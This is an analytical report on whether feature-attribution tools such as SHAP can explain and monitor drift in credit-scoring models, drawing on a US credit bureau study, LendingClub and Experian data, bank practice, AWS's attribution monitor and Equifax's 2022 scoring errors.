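| 4 loan products | 9.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 56 combinations of both | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

Two tools typically agreed on about seven of the ten features for a simple model but only two for a complex one. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement disappears after grouping related features, since one tool might list 30-day mortgage delinquencies and another 60-day ones.

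For the broad groups, this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many matches would occur by chance. Two random lists would match on about four features with 14 equal-sized groups, and on about seven with four. The real groups differ in size, which makes chance matches even more likely. The 56 narrow groups provide better evidence, because SHAP lists for complex models still agreed on 7.4 features, far more than chance would produce. The lists from different SHAP tools therefore mostly cover the same kinds of information, even when they name different features.

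Correlations between the listed features give a weaker result. On complex models, features in the same position on two lists had an average correlation of 0.25 (0.28 for SHAP lists), compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Many of the differences between lists are therefore not just swaps between near-duplicate features.

The researchers also compared each tool's lists for different models trained on the same data. SHAP lists for the two complex models shared 3.4 features on average. The models may have learned different patterns, so the differences between lists need not be errors. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) later found that, on credit card data from Taiwan, the strongest and weakest features kept similar SHAP ranks across models, while the ranks of those in the middle varied widely. An analyst can therefore trust the top few ranks more than the exact order further down.

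### Accounting for a change in behaviour

For the second task, the researchers applied the models to a mixture of credit card applicants from 2010 and 2015. Some of them applied before the people in the training data, so the test only approximates using a model on later applicants. If applicants differed from the training data in opposite directions in the two years, those differences could also have partly cancelled out.

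The models' performance got only slightly worse, with AUC falling by 0.017 for the simple models and 0.014 for the complex ones. The actual default rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the average prediction rose by 0.8 points for the simple models and 0.6 for the complex ones.

The models therefore predicted less than half of the increase in defaults. The comparison is rough, because the default rate covers only people whose outcomes are known and the predictions may cover more people. But it fits the theoretical limit on attributions, which could help explain the 0.6 to 0.8 points that the models predicted but not the additional defaults.

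The researchers compared three ways of choosing ten features that might explain the change:

- *Original importance lists* came from the first task, before anyone had seen the new data.
- *Distribution lists* named the features whose distributions had moved furthest, measured by the PSI, the KS test or the difference in averages.
- *Changed-importance lists* named the features whose importance had changed most when recalculated on the new data. One used SHAP and the other used permutation importance, which requires outcomes.

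To test a list, they resampled the old applicants until its ten features had the same distributions as in the new data. They then ran the model on this artificial population and measured how much of the real change it reproduced. In the table, 100% is a perfect match, and a higher figure means that the artificial population changed too much:

| Source of the ten features | Average prediction, simple | Average prediction, complex | Loss of AUC, simple | Loss of AUC, complex |
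|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original importance, SHAP | 91% | 147% | 29% | 26% |
| Original importance, permutation | 67% | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Original importance, LIME and counterfactual | 54% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Distribution lists | 94% | 302% | 36% | 36% |
| Changed-importance lists | 217% | 89% | 97% | 71% |
| Random features | 4% | 4% | 4% | 9% |

For the simple models, the original SHAP lists and the distribution lists reproduced the change in average prediction almost equally well. For the complex models, the average prediction had risen by 0.6 points. The changed-importance lists came closest, implying a rise of about 0.5 points, while the original SHAP lists implied about 0.9 and the distribution lists about 1.8, three times the real change. Blattner and colleagues suggest that other features in the model had offset the effect of the ten listed features. The differences are small in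 absolute terms.

The choice of SHAP software also mattered. On the complex models, the SHAP list that the study labels worst reproduced 39% of the change in average prediction. The one it labels best reproduced 195%, which is further from a perfect match of 100%.

The changed-importance lists did best on the loss of AUC, but their access to the new data may not be the reason. They also distorted the population so much that the PSI of the predictions was 24 times its real value for the simple models and almost six times for the complex ones. An artificial population this different from the real one could lose a similar amount of AUC for other reasons.

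All the other lists accounted for less than 40% of the lost AUC. The resampling imitates applicant shift in ten features, so the rest could come from other features or from relationship shift. Matching all the features at once might have helped separate these two causes, but the researchers did not try this. The LIME and counterfactual lists did worse than random features, although the researchers state in their summary that all the tools identified sources of change in every test.

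Another test was meant to include relationship shift. The researchers trained substitute models to imitate the original models using only the ten listed features, then compared how much AUC the substitutes and the originals lost between the two periods. Substitutes based on the original SHAP lists lost 83% as much AUC as the simple models and 121% as much as the complex ones. The figures were 96% and 231% for the distribution lists, and 86% and 111% for the changed-importance lists.

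These results are hard to interpret because ten random features gave 65% and 72%. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that the test's design may have produced part of the effect. Some of the published figures must also be wrong, because the overall average for the original lists on the complex models is 58%, while the averages for the separate types of tool range from 99% to 122%.

Across the three tests, the methods that had access to the new data did not systematically outperform the original importance lists. For lenders, this suggests that recalculating importance every month may add little to a good list made at launch.

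A list of influential features made at launch cannot detect a later change, because the list is the same in a good year and a bad one. In the first two tests, the researchers gave the ten features their new distributions. A lender would have to rely on ordinary monitoring to learn how the distributions had changed. It could use SHAP at launch to find the features with the most influence on predictions. This would help it decide which of the 652 PSI values to watch closely for signs of a change.

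### Limits of the test and later evidence

The companies knew that the data came from a different period and that the models' behaviour had changed, so their task was to diagnose the change rather than detect it. The study used only one new data set and included no stable periods, in which an alarm would have been false. It therefore provides no estimate of how often a tool would detect a failing model or raise a false alarm.

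Only four of the seven companies submitted answers to the second task, and the research team calculated the distribution lists itself. The study also does not identify which company produced which result, so a lender cannot use it to choose a monitoring product. It provides little evidence about how well such products work in general.

The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features. The companies received basic facts about these features, such as whether they were balances or ratios, but could not judge whether it made sense for a model to rely on them. The researchers also did not plant any leaks or data errors. The test therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the tools can find unexpected reliance.

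The models were also less refined than those lenders use, because the researchers did little manual feature selection and did not repeatedly review the models. A lender that removed near-duplicate features before training might find more agreement between tools than this study did.

Knowing which features matter is also not enough to fix a model. In the fair-lending part of the study, companies identified the features that contributed most to differences in predictions between racial and ethnic groups. Dropping a few of these features reduced the differences only slightly and made the models noticeably less accurate. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better.

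The researchers used real data, so they had no correct list of important features to compare against. They could show that a list was better than random or correlated features, but not that it contained the ten most important ones. Alonso Robisco and Carbo avoided this problem in *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* by creating artificial credit data and setting how strongly each feature was related to default. In one example with 40 features and 100,000 loans, SHAP ranked the most important feature first, but ranked the second most important third and the third most important eighth.

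Alonso Robisco and Carbo of Spain's central bank compared SHAP with permutation importance on 250 artificial data sets and found SHAP more accurate, particularly for boosted trees. This supports the US study's ranking of the methods. But they judged accuracy by which features matter in the data rather than which features the model uses. If a boosted-tree model made little use of the second most important feature, SHAP would be right to rank it lower, and their test would count that as an error. They also note that their method would need changes to cover very highly correlated features, which are common in credit bureau data.

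No one appears to have repeated the US test independently since 2023. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (December 2023) discusses the same results and reports that lenders, regulators and others still disagreed about whether explanations of finished models are enough. FinRegLab did not base its 2026 framework on a new test of the tools.

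## Explanations tracked over years of lending records

Tests on past lending records are closer to daily monitoring than the US credit bureau study was. A researcher can calculate attributions for each month or year of loans and check whether they changed along with how well the model predicted defaults. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), a study of models that analyse networks, notes that earlier researchers used attributions to warn of model failure without asking whether the warning comes before the failure, or how long before. The studies of lending records don't settle that question either, but several report enough figures to compare changes in attributions with changes in performance.

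### Two years of LendingClub loans

*CredWise* trained boosted trees with 18 features on 1.12 million LendingClub loans issued from 2007 to 2016. Without retraining the model, it ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value for the loans of 2017 and again for those of 2018. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.9959, where 1 means identical order. With 18 features, this value means that two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places and the others kept their ranks.

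The loans themselves changed much more:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 169,300 | 56,311 |
| Default rate | 23.1% | 15.8% |
| AUC | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Default rate among loans the model flagged as risky | 35.4% | 26.0% |
| PSI of utilisation, relative to 2007–2016 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| PSI of interest rate, relative to 2007–2016 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The stable ranking and the high PSI are not directly comparable, because the PSI compares each year with the training period, while the rank correlation compares 2018 with 2017. The 2018 ranking might have differed more from a ranking for the training period. Utilisation was also not among the five most important features, so a large shift in it may not have affected many predictions.

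The model ranked borrowers equally well in both years, so the attributions had no failure to reveal on that measure. However, its predicted default rates in 2018 differed from the actual rates by an average of 5.9 percentage points across groups of loans with similar predictions, even though the author had recalibrated the model. Its squared error in 2018 was 4% lower than that of a forecast that gives every borrower the year's actual default rate. The published figures for 2017 imply that its error was almost 10% lower than that of the same kind of forecast.

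Part of this decline would occur in any year with fewer defaults, and the 2017 figure may look better than it should if the recalibration used that year's loans. Still, the default rate among flagged loans fell by a quarter, and a risk manager who looked only at the feature ranking would have concluded that nothing had changed.

It is also unclear how much safer the 2018 borrowers were. *CredWise* includes only loans that borrowers had repaid in full or that the lender had written off. Most loans issued in 2018 were probably still running when the data ended, which would explain why that year has only a third as many loans as 2017. The 2018 loans that are included ended unusually early, whether through repayment or write-off. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns about the same selection in a public data set that keeps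 only finished loans. Its check for an effect of loan age was inconclusive, so it does not determine what caused the differences between years.

Two neighbouring years are too short a period to test monitoring. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They trained boosted trees on the loans issued before 2010 and applied the model to each year from 2010 to 2018. Its ability to rank borrowers declined gradually after 2012, and its AUC averaged 0.608 over the nine years. A model retrained every year averaged 0.661. Recalibrating the old model each year reduced its average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 points but left the AUC at 0.608, as expected, because recalibration adjusts the probabilities and largely preserves the order of the borrowers.

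The gap between 0.608 and 0.661 overstates what a lender could have gained by retraining. For the 2015 loans, for example, Rahman and Tabassum trained on loans issued from 2012 to 2014, but at the start of 2015 a lender would not yet have known the outcomes of most of the recent ones. They did not calculate attributions, but their results do show that model performance declines slowly on records of this kind. That decline would be a better test for an attribution monitor than the flat AUC in *CredWise*.

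### One model before and during the financial crisis

*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) provides the most informative comparison, although it was not about monitoring. The study used Experian credit bureau data from 2004 to 2013 to predict whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The researchers averaged the predictions of a neural network and boosted trees. They trained a new model on each quarter's data and tested it on records from two years later.

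They published SHAP rankings for three dates, and one model appears at two of them. The model trained on data from early 2006 was applied both to that quarter and to early 2008, when the crisis had begun. A third ranking comes from a model trained on the early 2008 data. Together they separate a change in borrowers from a change in the model:

| Feature | 2006 model, 2006 borrowers | 2006 model, 2008 borrowers | 2008 model, 2008 borrowers |
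|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of mortgages | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst status on any account | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Number of open credit cards | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Months since last delinquency of 30 to 180 days | 5 | 5 | 34 |
| Credit card debt | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Card debt as a share of all debt | 11 | 9 | 6 |

The top five features stayed in the same order when the researchers applied the same model to different borrowers. When they applied a retrained model to the same borrowers, the time since the last delinquency fell from fifth to 34th. Nearly all the changes in rank in this table therefore came from retraining.

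By 2008, the 2006 model was underestimating defaults. It predicted that 33.7% of the 2008 borrowers would default, but 35.4% did. If its average prediction for the 2006 borrowers matched their default rate of 32.5%, its predictions rose by only about 1.2 percentage points while the actual rate rose by 2.9. Neither the AUC of 0.925 nor the ranking showed this underestimate.

The models predicted too few defaults in every test quarter from 2006 to 2009 and too many in every quarter from 2010 to 2013, while the AUC stayed between 0.924 and 0.931. Once the outcomes were known, an analyst could have detected these errors by checking calibration alone.

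These rankings are a coarse test of attributions. The researchers drew a new reference sample from each group of borrowers, which can hide a shift, and reported average absolute values, which hide its direction. A detector trained on the full lists of attributions might have detected that the 2008 borrowers were different, but not how many more of them would default. The data also cover everyone with a credit record, while a lender's model scores only applicants.

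### Explanations adjusted to remain stable

A lender that retrains its model every year may want its explanations to stay consistent, so that similar applicants get similar reasons. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, proposed three ways to do this. The data cover 2015 to 2024, and the default rate rises from about 15% to over 23%. The data appear to be simulated, since the paper describes a "multi-year simulation" and leaves tests on real banking data to future work. John trained each year's boosted-tree model on data from all earlier years.

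John compared the feature importances of consecutive years with three measures:

- *Cosine similarity* compares the two lists of average attributions as directions, and is 1 if their proportions are the same. It ranged from 0.991 to 0.998.
- *Kendall's tau* compares the order of every pair of features, and ranged from 0.758 to 0.912. At 0.758, about 12% of the pairs have switched order.
- *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of features that appear in both top tens by the number that appear in either. It ranged from 0.818 to 1. A value of 0.818 means that the two lists share nine features.

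Cosine similarity is a poor warning signal because the largest attributions dominate it. In the final year, the three features with the largest attributions were loan amount (0.055), debt-to-income ratio (0.034) and credit score (0.023). If the credit score's attribution fell by a third and the other two did not change, the cosine similarity between the old and new values for these three features would still be 0.994. All three measures would also equal 1 if every attribution doubled.

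The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 throughout. John reports that calibration became less stable, but the evidence is indirect: the cut-off that best balanced missed defaults against false alarms changed from year to year. During the simulated recession, income and employment became more important and credit scores less so. Because a new model was trained each year, these shifts could not have warned a credit officer of the recession before its loan outcomes were known.

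John's first method adjusts each feature's SHAP values for how far the feature's distribution has shifted. The second replaces the reference data with a sliding window of recent applicants. The third trains a simple regression to approximate the SHAP values and corrects them when they deviate from past patterns. John concludes that the second and third methods made explanations considerably more stable, and reports a cosine similarity of about 0.995 and a Kendall's tau of about 0.89. Both figures are within the range of the unadjusted explanations, so the improvement was at best modest.

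The study also reports that the gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions fell by 0.026. Recalibration also adjusted the decision thresholds for each group, so this drop is not evidence that the steadier SHAP values made the model fairer.

Steadier explanations would be a disadvantage for monitoring, even if the methods that produce them worked perfectly. A sliding reference can hide the shift a monitor is supposed to detect, as can any reference that is refreshed, and smoothing SHAP values towards past patterns has a similar effect. A lender that uses such methods for reason codes should keep a second set of attributions, with a fixed reference, for monitoring.

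### Separating a new model from new data

Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, ran the same audit twice on simulated card payments from 2019 and 2020 to separate the effect of retraining from that of new data. In the first run, Wu trained boosted trees on three months of payments and explained their predictions for each of the next 21 months. In the second, Wu retrained the model every month before explaining its predictions.

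For each month, Wu calculated every feature's share of the total absolute attribution. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical shares, measured the change from one month to the next. Kendall's tau compared each month's ranking with the first:

| Payments explained | Average distance, fixed model | Average distance, retrained | Lowest tau, fixed model | Lowest tau, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
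| All | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Frauds only | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Riskiest 1% by score | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Across all payments, monthly retraining tripled the measured change. An analyst who had only the retrained models might have concluded that customers or fraudsters were behaving very differently, when most of the change came from the retraining.

Even the 0.012 for the fixed model seems to be mostly noise. Wu calculated it from 2,000 payments a month, and the distance was 0.017 with 1,000 payments and 0.009 with 5,000. If nothing had changed, chance differences between the samples would shrink with the square root of their size, from 0.017 to 0.012 to 0.008, which is close to what Wu found.

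Wu emphasises that attributions moved much more for frauds than for payments in general, so a chart of all payments can look flat while the explanations for frauds change. Sample size accounts for some of this difference, because there were only 258 to 592 frauds a month. Extending the square-root pattern to 400 cases gives a distance of about 0.027, roughly half of the 0.057 for frauds. The rest may be a real difference, or frauds may vary more from one another.

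A lender could apply the same idea by explaining its riskiest applicants separately. It could do this immediately, but it would have to wait for outcomes before charting defaulters separately. A lender needs a year or more to check whether a change in attributions accompanied worse predictions. A fraud team can check much sooner, because cardholders often dispute a fraudulent payment within weeks or months. Wu did not compare the monthly attributions with monthly performance, so the audit provides no evidence on whether they moved together.

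### How much rankings vary when nothing has changed

A lender that retrains its model needs to know how much the rankings would change even if borrowers didn't. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* measured this by training 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts with the same settings. The models differed only in their random seed, which determined the accounts and features sampled for each tree. They performed almost identically, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

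The study measured agreement between the 100 rankings with Kendall's W, where 1 means they are all identical. It was 0.98 for all 79 features and 0.93 for the top five, but only 0.34 for six features in the middle. The high overall figure is therefore little evidence that any particular mid-ranked feature has a stable rank. A flag for customers who carried over a balance in August ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st, so a jump of forty places for this feature could mean nothing, and it would not affect the model's accuracy.

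This variation is a noise floor, and an alarm should sound only for changes that exceed it. Suppose a lender retrains monthly and compares each feature's rank with the previous month's. The published rank counts make it possible to calculate how often the top five would move by chance alone:

| Feature | Ranks in 100 runs | Moves 2 or more places | Moves 3 or more | Moves 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
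| Credit limit | 1–2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-month payment delay in September | 1–3 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| September bill | 3–5 | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| September payment | 3–7 | 18.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| August payment | 4–9 | 31.3% | 10.3% | 1.7% |

If the lender investigated every move of two or more places, it could expect between six and seven false alarms a year from these five features. It could instead set a separate threshold for each feature, so that chance alone would trigger it at most 2% of the time. The thresholds would be two places for the first two features, three for the September bill and four for each of the payments. The lender could then expect about one false alarm every two and a half years. No threshold would be useful for the August balance flag, and the lender would do better to monitor the combined attribution of all the repayment features.

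The true noise floor is higher than these figures because all 100 models learned from the same accounts, whereas a lender's monthly models would each learn from a slightly different sample of borrowers. To include this variation in its estimate, the lender can retrain on random resamples of loans from a single period. Rare defaults may add further noise. The published version of *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* cites research on British mortgages in which SHAP values became less consistent as defaults became rarer relative to repayments. The Taiwanese accounts had a default rate of 22%, far above that of most mortgage portfolios.

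The floor, a W of 0.98, corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.98 between two runs, or very roughly a Kendall's tau of 0.87. John's values between yearly models range from 0.76 to 0.91, so they fall on both sides of 0.87. The data sets are too different for a strict comparison, but retraining noise could explain a good part of the instability that the adaptive methods were meant to correct.

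A fixed model has no retraining noise, so the lender needs another basis for its alarm threshold. It can draw many pairs of random batches from the reference period, each batch the size of a normal month, and calculate the distance between the two batches' attributions. If 99% of these distances are below 0.02, 0.02 is a reasonable threshold. The lender has to repeat this whenever the batch size changes. In Wu's data, a threshold of 0.015 would have been below the average distance with 1,000 payments a month and well above it with 5,000.

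### Too few failures, and uncertain dates

Better thresholds would limit false alarms, but researchers would still need a set of past failures to estimate how many a monitor misses. None of these studies defined such a set in advance. *CredWise* has one comparison between years, and the Experian study published rankings for three dates. The longer sequences in the studies by John and Wu come from simulated data, in which the changes may differ from those in real lending.

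Downturns are rare, so lenders will have few failures on which to test a monitor for a long time. A monitor that warned of three out of three past failures could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 37%, because a monitor with that rate would detect all three about one time in twenty. Lenders could collect more cases by pooling records across models and products, although models that fail in the same recession are not independent cases.

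Researchers also have to decide when each failure began, which is difficult while loans are young. A loan that has not defaulted after one year may still default in its third, so recent loans look safer than they are. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) counted drift alarms under different ways of labelling unfinished loans. Labelling them using only the defaults recorded so far produced 120 alarms. When each real drift could match only one alarm, 88 alarms were correct, 32 were false, and one real drift went undetected.

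The study then applied the chain ladder, a correction insurers use, which scales up the default count for young loans according to how older loans developed. For example, if earlier loans had typically shown 40% of their eventual defaults after two years, 20 defaults at that age would count as 50. This reduced false alarms from 32 to 9 but raised missed drifts from 1 to 20. More elaborate versions missed 27 drifts. A researcher testing whether attributions move before performance falls could therefore get different answers depending on how she treats unfinished loans, even with the same model and attributions.

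## Monitoring practice and reported failures at lenders

Lenders have to decide every month whether to investigate a model, usually with few loan outcomes to go on, while researchers can wait for old loans to mature before deciding when a model failed. FinRegLab's 2026 framework describes how some large US banks make this decision for machine-learning models. Citibank, Fifth Third Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony took part in the discussions behind the framework, but they don't necessarily endorse every practice in it. It refers to what "some" or "many" banks do without counting them, so it shows which practices exist but not how common they are.

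### How banks adapt their monitors

According to FinRegLab, reviewers at many banks use Shapley values and partial dependence plots before launch to check whether the relationships a model has learned make business sense. After launch, banks rely more on ordinary monitors, which they adapt to larger models.

The PSI needs adapting because some banks have traditionally calculated it for every input. A scorecard with ten features produces ten PSI values a month, while each of the larger models in the US credit bureau study would produce 652. If 3% of those crossed the alarm threshold in an ordinary month, staff would have about 20 alarms to investigate. The features behind them may really have shifted, but FinRegLab points out that many of these features contribute so little to the predictions that the model performs almost as well as before.

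Banks may therefore give more weight to the most predictive features. FinRegLab does not prescribe a formula, but a simple one multiplies each feature's PSI by $w_i$, its share of the total average absolute attribution:

$$\text{weighted PSI} = \sum_i w_i \,\text{PSI}_i$$

Suppose utilisation accounts for 20% of total attribution and has a PSI of 0.09, while a count of store-card enquiries accounts for 0.1% and has a PSI of 0.40. An unweighted monitor would flag only the enquiries. When each PSI is weighted by its feature's share of attribution, utilisation contributes 0.018 to the sum and the enquiries contribute 0.0004.

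Weights calculated at launch can hide a serious fault in a feature that rarely mattered before. Suppose 1% of applicants have a bankruptcy flag, which adds 2 to the log-odds. The flag's average absolute attribution is 0.04, or 2% of the total if the averages for all features sum to 2. A coding error then sets the flag for 30% of applicants. Its PSI rises to 1.09 but adds only 0.022 to the weighted sum, about as much as the harmless movement in utilisation. If the bank recalculates attributions for the new applicants against the old reference, the flag's average is 0.61, about fifteen times as high as before. A bank that weights its alarms should therefore also track current attributions, or keep a separate alarm for any feature with a very large PSI.

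Some banks have also added monitors that look for unusual combinations of values. FinRegLab considers these most useful when a model relies on interactions between features. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For two features with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, its square is

$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If card balance and utilisation have a correlation of 0.9, this monitor gives a score of 2.4 to an applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both. About three in ten applicants would score higher if the data were normally distributed. An applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other gets a score of 45, which would almost never happen by chance. If a faulty database query matched each applicant's balance with someone else's utilisation, the PSI of each feature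 would stay at zero, but this monitor would find thousands of such combinations. A sufficiently flexible classifier trained on the attributions of both features could find them too.

Some banks check calibration regularly. They give credit-risk staff updated tables of the odds of default at each score, so that staff can recalibrate the model or move the cut-off. Some also refit the model on recent loans to see whether it improves. FinRegLab reports that banks refit models less often for underwriting than for marketing or fraud, and that many agree on limits in advance so that a refit within those limits does not need full validation.

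*PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) criticizes the usual approach as reactive because lenders retrain only after performance has dropped substantially. It proposes training challenger models regularly and replacing the current model whenever a challenger does better on later loans. But it acknowledges that loan outcomes still take time to become known, so even the newest usable loans are about a year old when a model goes into service.

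### Reviewing reason codes

Lenders that generate reason codes from Shapley values already have a crude attribution monitor. FinRegLab describes how a lender compares a declined applicant with a reference group, adds up the attributions of features that belong to the same reason, and reports the four or five largest totals. In its example, four features that count late card payments have attributions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. If the lender listed them separately, they would fill all four places on the applicant's notice. Combined into one reason, they total 0.7 and take one place, leaving the other three for high utilisation (0.2), high unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

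Some banks track how often each reason comes up, because a change may mean that different people are applying. Here is an invented example for a lender that receives 5,000 applications a month:

| Main reason for declining | Usual month | This month | Usual share | Share this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 400 | 400 | 40% | 32% |
| High utilisation | 300 | 300 | 30% | 24% |
| Short credit history | 200 | 200 | 20% | 16% |
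| Too many recent enquiries | 100 | 350 | 10% | 28% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,250 | 100% | 100% |

The lender declined as many people for missed payments as before. The share of declines for missed payments fell, as did the other shares, only because the lender declined 250 more people for recent enquiries. Someone who looked only at the shares might wrongly conclude that missed payments had become less important.

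This table could have several causes. A price-comparison site may have brought in people who had already applied elsewhere. A new lender's marketing campaign may have added an enquiry to every file, as in du Pisanie and colleagues' example, in which case approved applicants would have more enquiries too. The lender may have lowered its cut-off from a 10% to an 8% risk of default, which could produce this table if many of the newly declined applicants had recent enquiries as their main weakness. Or a member of staff may have moved a feature from one reason to another.

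The lender can separate these causes by running last month's applications through this month's system. If the extra enquiry reasons appear there too, the lender's settings caused them. If they don't, the lender can compare enquiry counts for all applicants, including those it approved, and ask the credit bureau whether it has changed how it records enquiries.

The choice of reference group also affects the reasons. FinRegLab reports that many lenders compare declined applicants with approved ones, while others compare them with all applicants. If a lender updates its reference group, the reasons can change even for identical applicants. Some lenders instead measure how far each factor falls short of the maximum possible score, so they don't need to adjust the comparison whenever the cut-off changes.

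Only declined applicants receive reason codes, so the codes are poor at revealing faults that make people look safer. FinRegLab notes that a pandemic can leave abnormal behaviour in the data banks use to build and test models. Payment deferrals are one possible cause. Suppose a borrower who uses 60% of her credit would have missed two payments, but her bank lets her postpone them and reports the loan as up to date. The two-feature scorecard then puts her risk of default at 5.7% instead of 23.1%. A lender with a 10% cut-off approves her, so she receives no reason code.

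If many borrowers have postponed their payments, the PSI and the attributions for missed payments will change, but they would change in the same way if borrowers' finances had improved. Repayment outcomes may not quickly show which has happened, because borrowers cannot miss postponed payments until they come due.

FinRegLab also describes a test that lenders can repeat after launch to check whether the reasons are correct. The lender takes a declined applicant, replaces all the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, and runs the model again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop down the list. In the example above, late card payments disappear from the notice and high utilisation moves to first place. This test can detect a broken notice system, but a model that wrongly penalises a feature would pass it, because replacing that feature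 would still lower the predicted risk.

### A commercial attribution monitor

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a monitor that compares attributions directly. As AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains, the monitor, part of a product called SageMaker Clarify, ranks features by their total attribution in the training data and again in live data. It then compares the two rankings using a score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain):

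$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature in position $i$ in the training data, $f'_i$ is the feature in that position in the live data, and $a$ is a feature's attribution in the training data. Dividing by the logarithm gives the top positions more weight. A score of 1 means the order has not changed, and the monitor raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

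AWS gives an example from college admissions:

| Feature | Training | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The order has reversed. The numerator is now 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, and the denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The score is 0.715/1.040 = 0.69, so the monitor raises an alert.

Smaller changes in order may not trigger an alert. If SAT score and grade average swapped places, the score would be 0.93, even though the model's most important feature had changed. Changes in the live attributions affect the score only if they change the order. If the attribution of the SAT score fell from 0.70 to 0.21 and that of the grade average from 0.50 to 0.20, the score would still be 1.

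This makes the monitor resistant to noise, because two features with nearly equal attributions can swap places with almost no effect on the score. But the monitor would also miss some important failures. In the study of Experian records, the 2006 model underestimated defaults among the 2008 borrowers, but its top five features were in the same order for them, so the ranking score would have stayed close to 1.

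AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor, which includes this feature, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS does not plan to add new features. AWS has given no reason beyond "careful consideration", so the closure is not evidence that attribution monitoring failed.

### Equifax's wrong credit scores

The best-documented failure happened at a US credit bureau rather than a lender. Equifax sells lenders credit scores and the features used to calculate them. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that produced both. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the server began calculating some date-based features from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax then fed the wrong values into sound scoring models, including FICO's. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into a live system.

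Equifax (2022) said it fixed the error on 6 April, but the regulator and later company statements give 8 April. Counts of the people affected vary because they cover different groups. Over 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 of them the error was 25 points or more. Equifax counted fewer than 300,000 people whose scores had moved by at least 25 points, apparently in either direction. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports that a later settlement covers around 4 million people.

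Lenders learned of the error weeks after Equifax had fixed it. On 27 May, National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cited an industry source who said Equifax had first notified lenders about a week earlier. The mortgage financier Fannie Mae (2022) announced on 1 June that Equifax had recently told it about the error, and that the error might have affected about 12% of scores.

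Neither Equifax's statement nor the regulator's findings explain how the company discovered the error. According to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, Equifax measured the damage by comparing the scores and features it had calculated during the error with simulated values from the corrected system. If it had run the same comparison between the old and new code before 17 March, it would probably have found the error before any lender received a wrong score.

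A lender monitoring the PSI of its applicants' scores would almost certainly have missed the error. National Mortgage Professional's source said that under 9% of scores had moved by up to 10 points, under 3% by 11 to 20, and under 1% by more. Even if all these scores had fallen by the maximum for their group, assuming 50 points for the last group, the average would have dropped by only 2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, this drop gives a PSI of about 0.0004, far below the usual threshold of 0.1.

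Monitoring the date-based features would have worked better, but perhaps not well enough. Suppose the server's date was stuck at 17 March, and one feature was the number of enquiries in the past month. An applicant on 7 April who had three enquiries on 1 April should get a count of three, but the server might ignore them because they are dated after 17 March. Another applicant that day whose only enquiry was on 1 March should get a count of zero but would get one. These errors partly cancel out in the PSI. How much of the shift remains depends on the server's actual date, which the CFPB does not give.

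Attributions would have shown how much the wrong values mattered to a lender's own model, and might have pointed to the date-based features as a group. Errors that cancel out would have been hard to detect with attributions too. Loss attributions would have been too slow, since the error lasted only three weeks.

A much simpler check could have caught the error within a day. Equifax could have run a few unchanged test files through the server every morning. The age of the oldest account in each file should increase by one day each time, so a stuck date would have been obvious on 18 March.

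A second Equifax coding error, in the same month, would have been even harder to find by monitoring distributions. It duplicated disputed debts in the files of 46,400 people, about 0.02% of US adults, which is too few to move any PSI noticeably. The CFPB found that Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, Equifax found 10,000 more that its systems had created since at least January 2020. An automatic search for identical debts in the same file could have found these at any time.

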